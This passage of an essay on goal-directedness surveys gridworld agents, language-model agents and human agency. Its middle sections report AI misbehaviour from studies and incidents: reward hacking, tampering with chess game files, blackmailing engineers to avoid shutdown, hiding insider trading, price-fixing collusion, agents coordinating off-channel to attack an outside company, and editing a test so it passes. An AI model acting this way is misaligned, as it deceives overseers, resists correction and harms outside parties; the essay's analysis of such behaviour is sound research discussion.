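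Both measures have the advantage of giving answers in degrees or probabilities. But they are based on what a system does in the situations someone has examined, and the CoinRun agent seemed to want the coin until someone moved it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* suggests also applying its measure to a network's internal activity, which might reveal a difference in goals before it affects behaviour.

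### The policy and the process that trained it

The adaptation test classifies the same policies differently. Suppose someone rewires the cheese maze so that pressing "up" moves the mouse down. A mouse whose network stopped learning after training will still press "up" to reach the top, and will move further away. Retraining would produce a policy that presses "down". As with the thermostat, Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces.

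Moving the cheese would be a poor way to test this, because the mouse can see where the cheese is. A mouse that follows it to a new square is using the same policy with a different observation. Some frozen policies might pass the test without further training, though. An agent with a memory that had trained in many mazes with scrambled controls could learn to try each key first and then act on what it found. Whether a frozen policy passes therefore depends on what it learned to do with new information.

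A policy's failure to count as an agent isn't very reassuring. The mouse runs competently to the wrong corner whatever we call it, and an agent that presses the off-switch button keeps pressing it after training ends. The adaptation test is more useful for showing that the training process and the policy it produces may have different goals. The training process favours policies that earn reward, while the resulting policy may go to a corner.

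Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that we should expect this difference. Reward strengthens whatever computation led to it. If a robot gets reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens its ability to recognise rubbish and its tendency to pick it up. Training doesn't automatically make the robot want reward. Even if the robot later learns that someone delivers the reward by pressing a button, it has no reason to seize the button unless training has already strengthened thoughts about getting reward.

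Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward as strongly as it selects for seeking reward. He is answering the objection that training selects policies for high reward, so it should eventually produce policies that seek reward. In CoinRun, for example, a policy that ran to the end of the level earned exactly as much in training as one that sought the coin or the reward itself.

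But in the tomato garden, both algorithms found a way to use the bucket to get reward without doing the task, and training strengthened this behavior. The agents found the bucket because the grid is tiny and they tried actions at random. Turner thinks an agent in the real world wouldn't explore so thoroughly, partly because trying everything would soon destroy it. If he is right, gridworlds make agents look more likely to pursue reward than larger systems would be.

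Turner's argument is mainly about methods that adjust a policy directly, and he expects it to be less reliable for systems that do a lot of explicit search. It also assumes that an agent doesn't think about reward early in training. Turner has since acknowledged that a language model might, because it has read about reward before its reinforcement learning begins.

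## Language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop, where it can call tools and use the results to continue towards a task. A familiar example is a coding assistant that searches a project, edits its files and runs its tests. Unlike gridworld agents, language-model agents work on ordinary computers and take instructions from people in plain language.

Developers build a language-model agent in stages. In pre-training, a neural network learns to predict how a text continues from an enormous collection of books, web pages and code. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post from Anthropic, explains why prediction teaches the network so much. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, the network has to be able to multiply. To continue a story in which a woman asks an ex-colleague for a reference and he secretly wants the same job, it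 has to keep track of what each of them wants and knows.

The pre-trained network will continue any text, including a dialogue between a user and a helpful assistant. Post-training brings the assistant's lines closer to what the developer wants by making helpful and accurate responses more likely and harmful ones less likely. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train the network to reason at length before it answers and to succeed at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing code that passes tests.

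Finally, ordinary software runs the network in a loop. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, contrasts a model on its own, which turns a prompt into a response and retains nothing, with an agent, which builds up a record of what has happened and keeps acting on its surroundings.

### Three turns of the loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix an online shop's checkout, which is failing a test. The software around the network, often called a scaffold, sends it the request and a list of tools for running commands and for reading and editing files.

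- In the first turn, the network writes a command to run the tests. The scaffold runs it and adds the output to the record: a £100 order with a 10 per cent discount should cost £90, but the shop charges £81.
- In the second turn, the network receives the whole record so far. A price of £81 is what remains after two discounts of 10 per cent, so the network asks to read the two files that deal with discounts. The scaffold adds their contents, which show that both files apply the discount.
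- In the third turn, the network writes an edit that removes one of the discounts and a command to run the tests again. The scaffold carries out both and reports that the tests pass.

The network then writes a summary for the user instead of calling a tool, and the loop stops.

Only the record carried over between turns, and the network itself didn't change. Agents on longer tasks may also save notes for themselves. The agent came up with its plan only after the user made the request. Foster calls this open-ended policy generation, and contrasts it with software that restores a group of computers to a specified state by following steps a developer wrote in advance. A chess engine also finds new plans, but it searches using exact rules that someone supplied, whereas nobody gave the coding agent a model of how this shop's code would respond to an edit.

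The agent's goal was given in words, which leave some things unspecified. The agent could also have made the test pass by changing it to expect £81. Whether an agent does this depends on how it interprets the request and on what its training rewarded.

This kind of agent can also pass some versions of the adaptation test without retraining. If the user mentions that two tools have swapped names, a capable agent will adjust, whereas the mouse with the frozen network would keep pressing the wrong key.

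### The network, the character and the running system

The agent behaved as if its goal were to repair the checkout, but it is not obvious what had this goal. It could have been the network, the assistant character whose words the network produces, or the whole running system, including the scaffold and the record.

In 2022, a writer using the name janus set out the simulator view, that the network simulates characters and need not share their goals. Murray Shanahan and colleagues (2023) similarly described chatbots as playing roles. Marks and colleagues credit both with earlier versions of their account, in which pre-training teaches the network to simulate many characters and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They think it is risky to attribute beliefs and goals to the network but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as readers do with characters in a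 story.

If this account is right, training the network to give a certain response should make the Assistant more like a character who would give it. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to simple requests, and it began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. The same examples didn't have this effect when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. That fits the account, because someone who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious, while someone who writes bad code on request is only following instructions.

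Evidence from inside networks supports the same conclusion. In a version of GPT-4o that had become malicious after narrow training of this kind, researchers found a pattern of activity that also appears when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters. The bad behaviour increased when they strengthened the pattern and decreased when they suppressed it. Marks and colleagues warn, however, that current methods may be better at finding patterns from pre-training than patterns created by post-training, which would make the evidence look more favourable than it is.

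They also leave open whether the Assistant is the only source of agency. The network might have goals of its own and play the Assistant only because this serves them, or it might resemble a computer's operating system, which runs the Assistant without using it for anything. In a simulated business, Claude Opus 4.6 colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations to maximise profit. The network may have been simulating a ruthless businessperson, but the behaviour alone doesn't show that. In a shorter account, *The persona selection model*, Anthropic is confident that the theory describes an important part of how assistants behave but less confident that it is complete.

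Others expect training on long tasks to produce ordinary goal pursuit, whatever character the network started with. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about training and wanting, reward could strengthen useful habits that no character in a human text ever had. A reader in a LessWrong discussion of *the persona selection model* pointed out a similar prediction in *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast of AI progress in which reinforcement learning comes to use more computing power than pre-training and distorts the existing persona. The two accounts are compatible, since a character can come from human text and later be changed by reward.

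The shop example suggests that different kinds of goal belong to different parts of an agent. If the operator replaced the network with another company's model after the second turn, the new model would read the record and probably finish the repair. The goal of fixing the checkout therefore belongs to the running system. But the new model might be more likely to change the test instead of the code, so such dispositions belong to the network or to the character it produces.

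### Whether models try their best

A model that fails at a task may lack the ability or may not be using it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They defined goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its abilities towards a goal it has been given, and measured it as

(actual result − random result) / (achievable result − random result)

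where the achievable result is what the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means that the model is doing as well as it can, even if the result is poor.

The experiments used simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. In the simplest task, a model was given three, four or five blocks and had to build the tallest tower it could from two of them. Each measurement had a random error, typically about 10 per cent of the block's height, but the model could measure as often as it liked and take the average. With five blocks, towers built from two random blocks average 15 cm, and towers built from the two tallest average 17.5 cm. Suppose a model estimates heights accurately enough, when that is its only task, to build towers averaging 17.4 cm, but the towers it actually builds average 16.8 cm. Its score is (16.8 − 15)/(17.4 − 15) = 0.75.

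In other tasks, models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. One version replaced 20 per cent of the models' actions with random ones and sometimes interrupted the models with passages from Wikipedia. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks.

Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. All the models took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once. The most goal-directed models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored close enough to the full score of 1 that the experiment couldn't rule out full goal-directedness. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results,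 but they remained well below what it could have achieved.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task. Except for the Gemini models, they also ranked similarly on a separate test of whether they would rebuild a fallen tower. This suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model and not just a reaction to one prompt. But a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model lacks goals. As Everitt and colleagues note, developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which would discourage them from measuring a block ten times. The method is now more useful than the ranking, because the scores are from early 2025 and newer models have since replaced all eight.

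### Preferences that may not motivate

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for values that nobody had given the models, whereas Everitt and colleagues had measured how models pursued a goal stated in the prompt. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers swapped the order of the options to cancel out any tendency to choose the first.

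They then fitted a utility function to the answers. Each outcome gets an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²))

where Φ turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If x is one unit better than y and the two variances add up to 1, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. A good fit means that a single ranking, with some noise, explains the choices.

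The fit improved as models became larger. The largest models had circular preferences (x over y, y over z and z over x) in less than 1 per cent of sets of three outcomes, whereas random choices would be circular in a quarter of them. These models also chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time when they answered open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire. Some of the values were disturbing. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and larger models were less favourable to outcomes in which their own preferences had changed.

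A utility function fitted to half of someone's choices can fail to predict the other half, whereas Shah's function fits any choices. The models' choices therefore contain real structure, but it is less clear that this structure consists of values.

*Utility Engineering* gave the models no way to express indifference. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison of countries, using GPT-4o, and found unequal preferences when the model had to favour one side. When the scale included a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries. This is a serious problem for the claim that the model values some nationalities more, but it isn't decisive. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model may deny such a preference when asked directly, and developers have good reason to train models to stay neutral on this subject.

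A better test of whether a preference matters is whether it motivates anything. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first confirmed that seven newer models had consistent rankings of outcomes. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. A panel of other language models compared the two entries without knowing which outcome was at stake in each.

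Across 8,400 pairs, entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons that weren't ties, which is indistinguishable from chance. Other changes to the prompt had much larger effects:

- Entries written after an appeal to make a strong effort won 76.8 per cent of the time against entries written without one.
- Entries by a model that the prompt called "world-class" won 61.2 per cent of the time against entries by one it called "skilled".
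- Entries written for a harmful cause won only 40.5 per cent of the time against entries written for no cause.

The models' response to the appeal for effort shows that they could have written better entries, and their response to the harmful causes shows that they took some account of the consequences. So the rankings, though consistent, most likely did not work as incentives, which would explain the first result. The rankings may still affect other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences matched their advice on donations and the requests they refused.

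Models have also looked less consistent in studies of what they choose in practice than when asked directly about their preferences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites a study by Yamin and colleagues that found only moderate coherence in models' choices, and one by Huang and colleagues in which different models stated nearly identical values but often didn't act on them.

### Systematic and inconsistent errors

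If an AI system pursued the wrong goal, we would expect it to fail in the same direction again and again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how often this happens. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance measures how much the results differ from each other. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose a coding agent passes a test in 70 per cent of its attempts, and that a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Its average result is 0.7, so the squared bias is 0.3² = 0.09 and the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The incoherence is therefore 0.21/(0.09 + 0.21) = 0.7. An agent that failed every time would have an incoherence of 0.

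Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. This is partly because difficult questions take longer. But when the researchers compared attempts at the same question, the longer attempts were still more incoherent, though about as accurate. When they asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it gave a different response almost every time, which is hard to reconcile with a settled wish to survive.

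Larger models were not always more coherent. Within the Qwen3 family, incoherence fell with size on easy questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained networks of different sizes to imitate, step by step, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they seemed to learn the goal before learning to pursue it reliably.

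Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI will more often resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a bad goal. Their evidence supports this for tasks like the ones they tested, which had a correct answer and, they believe, no important flaw in what training had rewarded. Where training rewards the wrong thing, they expect the resulting bias to come to dominate as models improve. Their measure of incoherence can also mislead. For a single test, incoherence equals the pass rate, so an agent that succeeds 95 per cent of the time scores 0.95 despite being mostly consistent. An agent that consistently tried to cheat, but used a different method each time, could also look incoherent if each method failed different tests.

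Averaging many answers to the same question reduces variance, but an agent acting in the world often can't average over repeated attempts because its actions are hard to undo. A thermostat's errors don't accumulate, because each reading corrects the last one. A language-model agent's errors may accumulate, depending on how well it detects and corrects them.

### Cheating, blackmail and a real attack

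In 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that some language models told to beat a strong chess engine tampered with the game's files instead of outplaying it. The result bears directly on the dispute between Omohundro and the Utrecht author. The models could run commands on the computer that hosted the game, and some of them treated that computer as part of the task. The result doesn't show that they cared about winning beyond that game or about staying switched on.

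Other experiments gave models a reason to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a case study from the previous year in which models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers to prevent a shutdown. The situations were fictional, and as with the chatbot in Hinton's story, the researchers may have supplied the motive.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) develops this objection with an imagined program that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it will trade and then deny doing so, which looks like deceit, but the denial isn't meant to mislead anyone. In a well-known experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, GPT-4 played an investment manager under pressure to perform, traded on an insider tip and hid this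 from its own manager. Shkolnikov argues that the prompt supplied the role and its objective, so the experiment doesn't show that the model had an objective of its own.

Shkolnikov's own experiments with two families of models gave mixed results. Some behaviour that looked deceptive had a more innocent cause, but in other cases the model's preference for a misleading answer changed with what the recipient knew. The objection is strong against the claim that a wish to survive or deceive arose by itself. It matters less to someone deciding whether to deploy the system, because, as Shkolnikov accepts, a model that will blackmail people in some scenarios is dangerous wherever the motive came from.

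In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation in August. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised shared board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test would score them, and were less interested in stealing the answers.

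The cybersecurity test gave the agents a reason to look for weaknesses, but attacking an outside company was not part of it. If METR is right about the motive, the attack was an instrumental goal that arose from an ordinary assignment. This explanation does not require the agents to have wanted to survive or gain power.

The incident also complicates the view that AI failures are purposeless accidents, because hundreds of agents worked towards the same end for long enough to cause real harm. But the agents weren't independent examples, since they could read each other's messages and one agent's idea could become part of another's record. The goal may have belonged to the group as a whole, in which case an experimenter who ran each agent alone might have found nothing like it.

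### Two reasons to deny that they have goals

Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who studies the evolution of agency, considers a thermostat closer to being an agent than a language model is. His theory explains agency through feedback control, which a thermostat has in a very simple form. A language model on its own produces text but receives no feedback about the text's effects.

This is a good argument about the network alone but a much weaker one about the running system. The coding agent ran the tests, compared the result with what the user had asked for, changed the code and ran the tests again. Its goal came from the user, but a thermostat's set point also comes from a person. The agent has no need of its own that the goal serves, such as an animal's need for food, which is a reason to distinguish it from animals but not to rank it below a thermostat.

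Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They mainly criticise measures based on how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour, and they test these measures on variations of the mouse-and-cheese example. In one variation, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse will fall in no matter which way it goes. Wandering at random then works as well as any other way of reaching the black hole, and whether the mouse counts as pursuing it depends on how the modeller describes the mouse's choices and their effects.

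Rajcic and Søgaard also ask what the goal is. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or not to be hungry. The same question applies to a language model that blocks an administrator's access to its server, since it might be protecting itself, protecting the server or following an old instruction. The problem is harder with two mice, because the best move for each may depend on what the other will do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score for goal-directedness measures only how well a formal model fits the system.

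Much of this is right, but the conclusion is less damaging than it sounds. How well a model fits a system is an objective fact. Dennett argued similarly that the success of the intentional stance is objective. Experiments can also distinguish between some of the rival goals, for example by offering the mouse a different cheese or telling the language model that the old instruction no longer applies. The objection about several agents is harder to answer. In the July incident, each agent's aims depended partly on messages from the others, and a measure for single agents would leave that out.

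Another reason not to rely on behaviour alone is that a system with bad goals may behave well because doing so serves those goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that good behaviour therefore becomes weaker evidence of alignment as systems become more capable, and that researchers should also examine a system's internal activity.

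### Prompts, self-descriptions and new designs

Language-model agents are the only systems compared so far that companies sell as general-purpose assistants, so they are the natural example for arguments about AI that people already use. They also make it easy to picture a goal as something a person states in ordinary language. The difficulty with Omohundro's robot was that it would do exactly what its formula specified, whereas with a language-model agent it is more often that the request has several reasonable readings and that other text in the record can change what the agent is trying to do.

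A language-model agent may have lasting goals even though each new prompt gives it a new task, just as a contractor who takes on a new job every week may cut corners on all of them. The stable rankings that Everitt and colleagues found, and the spread of effects from training on insecure code to unrelated conversations, suggest that models have dispositions that persist from one prompt to the next.

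A model's statements about itself are a poor guide to these dispositions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" when explaining why people crave sugar, and a Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model continued the text by naming the goal as making paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it very unlikely that training gave the model this goal. Paperclips are a standard example in writing about dangerous AI, and the network was probably producing a plausible secret for an AI character.

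Shkolnikov demonstrates the same problem with a game. A user asks a model to choose a secret number between 1 and 10 and reply only that it is done. Several turns later, the user asks for the number. If the model's replies contain no randomness before that last question, the model is in the same state each time the game reaches it. If the final reply is random, the model may answer 7 in one game and 3 in another. It can't have chosen a different number in each game beforehand, even if it says it chose one at the start. A model may similarly make up its explanation of why it took an action several turns earlier.

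The designs are also changing quickly. In early 2025, Everitt and colleagues had to leave out models that reason at length, because these often made up the results of their actions instead of waiting for the real ones. Just over a year later, METR was investigating what 1,200 agents had written to one another.

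## Humans

Alignment researchers often treat humans as the default example of an agent. Humans are the only generally capable agents whose behaviour anyone has observed for long. The same person can run a shop, learn shogi and bring up a child. Researchers also describe agents with words such as "belief", "desire" and "intention", which people used for human minds long before McCarthy ascribed beliefs to a thermostat.

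Kenton and colleagues suggest that humans might be the most prototypical agents. They explain that people pass the adaptation test so reliably because they usually change what they do once they learn that their actions have different consequences, and it is easy to let them know. A mouse may have to slip on the ice many times before it adjusts, whereas an experimenter can warn a person. But they also remark that humans may be almost perfectly agentic in some contexts and "manipulable like tools" in others.

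The philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that people who write about alignment generally expect advanced AI to behave roughly like the agents of economics, game theory and human social life. These are two different examples, because the agents of economic theory usually maximise expected utility and people often don't.

### Reasons, desires about desires, and plans

*Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001) reprints the 1963 paper that set out what became the standard account of acting for a reason. On this account, a reason has two parts, a "pro attitude" towards actions of some kind and a belief that the action is of that kind. Pro attitudes include lifelong values and passing urges. A man might want all his life to drink a can of paint without ever thinking it worth doing.

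Suppose someone flips a switch to light a room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. This is one action, but the person's reason explains it as turning on the light, not as alerting the prowler. The adaptation test gives the same result, because the person would stop using the switch if it no longer turned on the light, but would keep using it if it only stopped alerting prowlers.

Davidson's most important claim was that a person acts for a reason only if that reason causes the action. Someone can have a reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason. An editor might dislike an author and also see real faults in her manuscript. Both are reasons to reject it, but only the one that caused the rejection explains it. Davidson later saw that causation isn't enough. He imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope, and is so unnerved by the thought that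 he loosens his grip. The climber's desire caused him to let go, but he didn't do it on purpose.

A machine would therefore need internal states that work as beliefs and pro attitudes, and these would have to produce its behaviour in the right way. This is a stricter condition than Dennett's intentional stance, which requires only that ascribing such states predicts behaviour well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, Davidson also held that only creatures with language have these attitudes, which would rule out the mouse and the chess engine.

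*Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt, 1971) argues that people differ from other creatures that want things because people also have desires about their desires. An unwilling addict craves a drug but wants the craving not to move him to act. A "wanton" may reason well about how to get what it wants but doesn't care which of its desires it acts on. To be a person in Frankfurt's sense, a machine would have to represent its own motives and want some of them, and not others, to govern what it does.

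Protecting its goal isn't enough for Omohundro's chess robot to meet this condition. The robot resists learning to value draughts because it would then play less chess. The unwilling addict, by contrast, would gladly take a pill that removed his craving. People are therefore an awkward example for the claim that capable agents protect their goals. A defender of the claim can reply that the addict's real goals are his deeper desires, which the pill serves, but then we need a way to tell which desires are the real ones.

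Michael Bratman argued that intentions are not just combinations of beliefs and desires, because they settle what to do. Someone who has decided to take Tuesday's train can stop comparing trains and book a hotel for Tuesday night. Some intentions are general policies about which desires to count as reasons, such as a policy of giving no weight to the wish for revenge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, for Bratman, these policies represent the agent's own standpoint because they help to unify a person's life over time. On this account, a machine would need commitments that last, limit its later deliberation and remain open to revision. A language-model agent that writes a plan in its notes and follows it has something similar, unlike a chess engine that works out its move afresh each turn.

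*A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) describes an experiment that shows how firmly people hold to plans. Participants in a gridworld had to reach either of two equally distant targets as fast as they could. After they planned a route, an apparently random disruption moved them closer to the target they hadn't chosen. Switching would have been faster, but they typically kept going to the original one. An expected-utility maximiser that cared only about speed would have switched. A planner who saves effort by not reconsidering decisions might well do what the participants did, even though it took longer in this case.

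These accounts are more compatible than they seem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Alfred Mele's view that Davidson's theory explains intentional action in general, while Frankfurt and Bratman describe more refined kinds of human agency. A machine that met only Davidson's conditions could still be dangerous. The other two accounts are more useful for predicting whether a machine would welcome a change to its goals or keep to a plan after circumstances changed.

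### Choices that break expected utility

In *Prospect Theory*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1979) gave students and university staff hypothetical choices between gambles. They adapted two of the choices from an example by the French economist Maurice Allais. The prizes were in Israeli pounds, at a time when a typical family earned about 3,000 a month.

| Problem | Option | Prize | Share choosing it |
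|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 33% chance of 2,500, 66% chance of 2,400, 1% chance of nothing | 18% |
| 1 | B | 2,400 for certain | 82% |
| 2 | C | 33% chance of 2,500, otherwise nothing | 83% |
| 2 | D | 34% chance of 2,400, otherwise nothing | 17% |

Most people preferred B to A and C to D, and no utility function over amounts of money allows both. Let u(x) be the utility of winning x, with u(0) = 0. Someone who maximises expected utility and prefers B to A must have

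u(2,400) > 0.33 u(2,500) + 0.66 u(2,400)

Subtracting 0.66 u(2,400) from both sides gives

0.34 u(2,400) > 0.33 u(2,500)

But someone who prefers C to D must have

0.33 u(2,500) > 0.34 u(2,400)

which is exactly the reverse. A strong dislike of risk can't explain the pattern, because the derivation works for any function u. Problem 2 is Problem 1 with a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 taken away from both options, and under expected utility, removing the same thing from both sides can't change which is better. Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is that people give too little weight to merely probable outcomes compared with certain ones. The 1 per cent chance of nothing counts for a lot when the alternative is a sure thing and for much less when both options are risky.

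Another set of problems shows that the way a gamble is described can change what people choose. Offered 3,000 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, 80 per cent of people took the sure 3,000. When Kahneman and Tversky divided both chances by four, to 25 per cent and 20 per cent, 65 per cent chose the chance of 4,000. They then described a game with two stages. The first stage had a 75 per cent chance of ending the game with nothing. Anyone who reached the second stage would receive either 3,000 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, and had to choose between them before the game began. The overall chances were again 25 per cent and 20 per cent, but 78 per cent picked the 3,000.

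The usual reply is that expected utility theory describes how an ideal agent would choose, not how people do. Kahneman and Tversky criticised the theory only as a description of people's choices, so their results don't contradict this reply. Leonard Savage, who helped develop the modern theory, made the inconsistent choices himself when he first saw Allais's example. On reflection, he decided he had made a mistake and changed one of them.

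A more ambitious reply is that agents face pressure to be coherent because incoherence costs them money. Suppose someone whose preferences depend on how options are described holds a ticket with a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. A trader offers her a ticket with a 20 per cent chance of 4,000, and she pays a pound to swap. The trader then describes both tickets as two-stage games, and she pays another pound to swap back, which leaves her with her original ticket and two pounds less.

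This gives her a reason to change, but it doesn't determine how much. She could stop dealing with that trader and keep the same preferences everywhere else. To remove the inconsistency in the first table, she could switch to A or to D, and the argument doesn't favour either. Training could put similar pressure on an AI system, but it would correct only the inconsistencies that reduced its reward. People have built banks and insurance companies without becoming coherent in this sense. An argument that takes its idea of general competence from humans and its idea of coherent preferences from economics therefore has to show why a generally competent agent would have coherent preferences.

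### Habits and goals

Psychologists distinguish goal-directed actions, which depend on how much someone currently values the result, from habits, which a familiar situation triggers directly. They can tell the two apart with outcome-devaluation experiments.

A rat first learns to press a lever for sugar pellets. Then, away from the lever, the experimenter makes the pellets less attractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by giving it a drug that makes it ill after eating them. Finally, the experimenter gives the lever back but has to withhold the pellets, because otherwise the rat could learn during the test that pressing now brings something unpleasant. A rat that pressed to get pellets will press less than before, while one that pressed out of habit will carry on.

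In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson found that moderately trained rats pressed less after the pellets were devalued. Adams also found that rats trained for 500 rewarded presses instead of 100 kept pressing much as if the pellets had not been devalued. Practice had apparently turned a goal-directed action into a habit. A rat could therefore pass a version of the adaptation test early in training and fail it later, so the answer depends on the behaviour tested as well as on the animal.

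The same change is harder to produce in people. Humans do have habits, such as driving to an old address after moving house, but Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported in 2018 that five attempts to create them in the laboratory had failed. Molinaro and Collins do report a related effect, that being full weakens the brain's response to food and changes how people choose and learn when they are working for it.

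They also argue that a person's goals help determine what counts as a reward. A skier looking for friends and one trying to win a race will find different things rewarding on the same slope. People can even immediately value something new and neutral, and learn from it, if it fits their current goal. Rewards and goals seem to shape each other in people, whereas in CoinRun the designers fixed the reward and training shaped the agent's goal.

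### Values that grow from reward

Turner and the AI researcher Quintin Pope proposed shard theory to explain how people come to have values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, defines a shard as an influence on decisions that was produced by past reward and is active in some contexts. When someone sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to visit the friend or tell a joke. After many such events, the person has a shard that inclines them towards friendship when friends are around or come to mind. Other shards incline the person towards food or comfort, and shards compete by making the person more or less likely to choose the plans they consider.

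A person formed in this way values the friend, not the reward signal in the brain. This applies Turner's claim about trained networks to people. *Reward is not the optimization target* adds that we shouldn't think of reward as a utility function, because a utility function measures how good outcomes are, whereas reward changes how the agent thinks. Turner later recalled on his website, TurnTrout, that prominent thinkers in 2022 had seemed to assume that reinforcement-learning agents would pursue reward by definition. Humans are a good counterexample, since many people refuse to try a drug even though they know it would stimulate their reward system intensely.

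The lesson for AI depends on how closely human development resembles training. Interviewing Pope on the podcast AXRP (2023), the host described shard theory as focusing on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. The theory's supporters argue that genes can't directly install a value such as fear of death, because the concept of death forms in a place in the brain that can't be predicted from the genes. They conclude that simple rewards and a general ability to learn must produce most human values. Critics answered that some political attitudes are partly heritable. A possible reply is that genes affect how a brain learns without specifying what it will come to value.

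ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, compares the theory with research on learning and finds that the theory's emphasis on context fits conditioning well, but that it leaves out top-down influences, which may make values less tied to particular situations. The findings that Molinaro and Collins collect support this criticism. Someone who resolves to become a doctor may begin to enjoy chemistry because it serves that goal, without being rewarded for chemistry for years.

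Byrnes, who criticised Silver and Sutton's plan for controlling their agents, also starts from the brain but draws a less hopeful conclusion. He divides it into a learning system, which includes the cortex and begins with almost no knowledge of the world, and a steering system, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem. The steering system contains innate drives such as hunger, aversion to pain and an interest in other people's feelings. It doesn't interpret the learning system's ideas, but its signals make some of them attractive and others unpleasant. A child who burns a hand on a stove soon dislikes any plan that involves touching one, even though the human genome contains no information about stoves.

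Byrnes and the shard theorists agree that people learn most of what they value, but they disagree about how much the particular rewards matter. Turner and Pope take humans as evidence that fairly crude rewards can produce a being that cares about others. Byrnes thinks caring about others depends on social drives that evolution supplied, and that a system that learned equally well without them would resemble a very capable person with no compassion or guilt. People with strong psychopathic traits are some evidence for his view, since many of them grow up with much the same praise and punishment as everyone else.

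Another objection to the comparison is that children learn among people who are hard to fool and about as capable as the children will become. An AI system might learn that misleading its trainers brings approval. Turner's side can answer that developers control an AI's rewards far more completely than parents control a child's, but that control helps only if the developers can tell which behaviour deserves a reward.

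### Clean and messy goals

Carlsmith's contrast between clean and messy goal-directedness comes from a report on scheming, which is when an AI system behaves well during training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. A system with clean goal-directedness has what he calls a goal slot and a separate engine for pursuing whatever is in the slot. Changing the goal redirects the engine without altering it. The hand-written chess engine is close to this, because someone can change what counts as a win without changing the search. In a messy system, goals emerge from a tangle of rules of thumb, impulses and desires that different situations trigger, which makes it hard to separate the system's goals from its beliefs and abilities.

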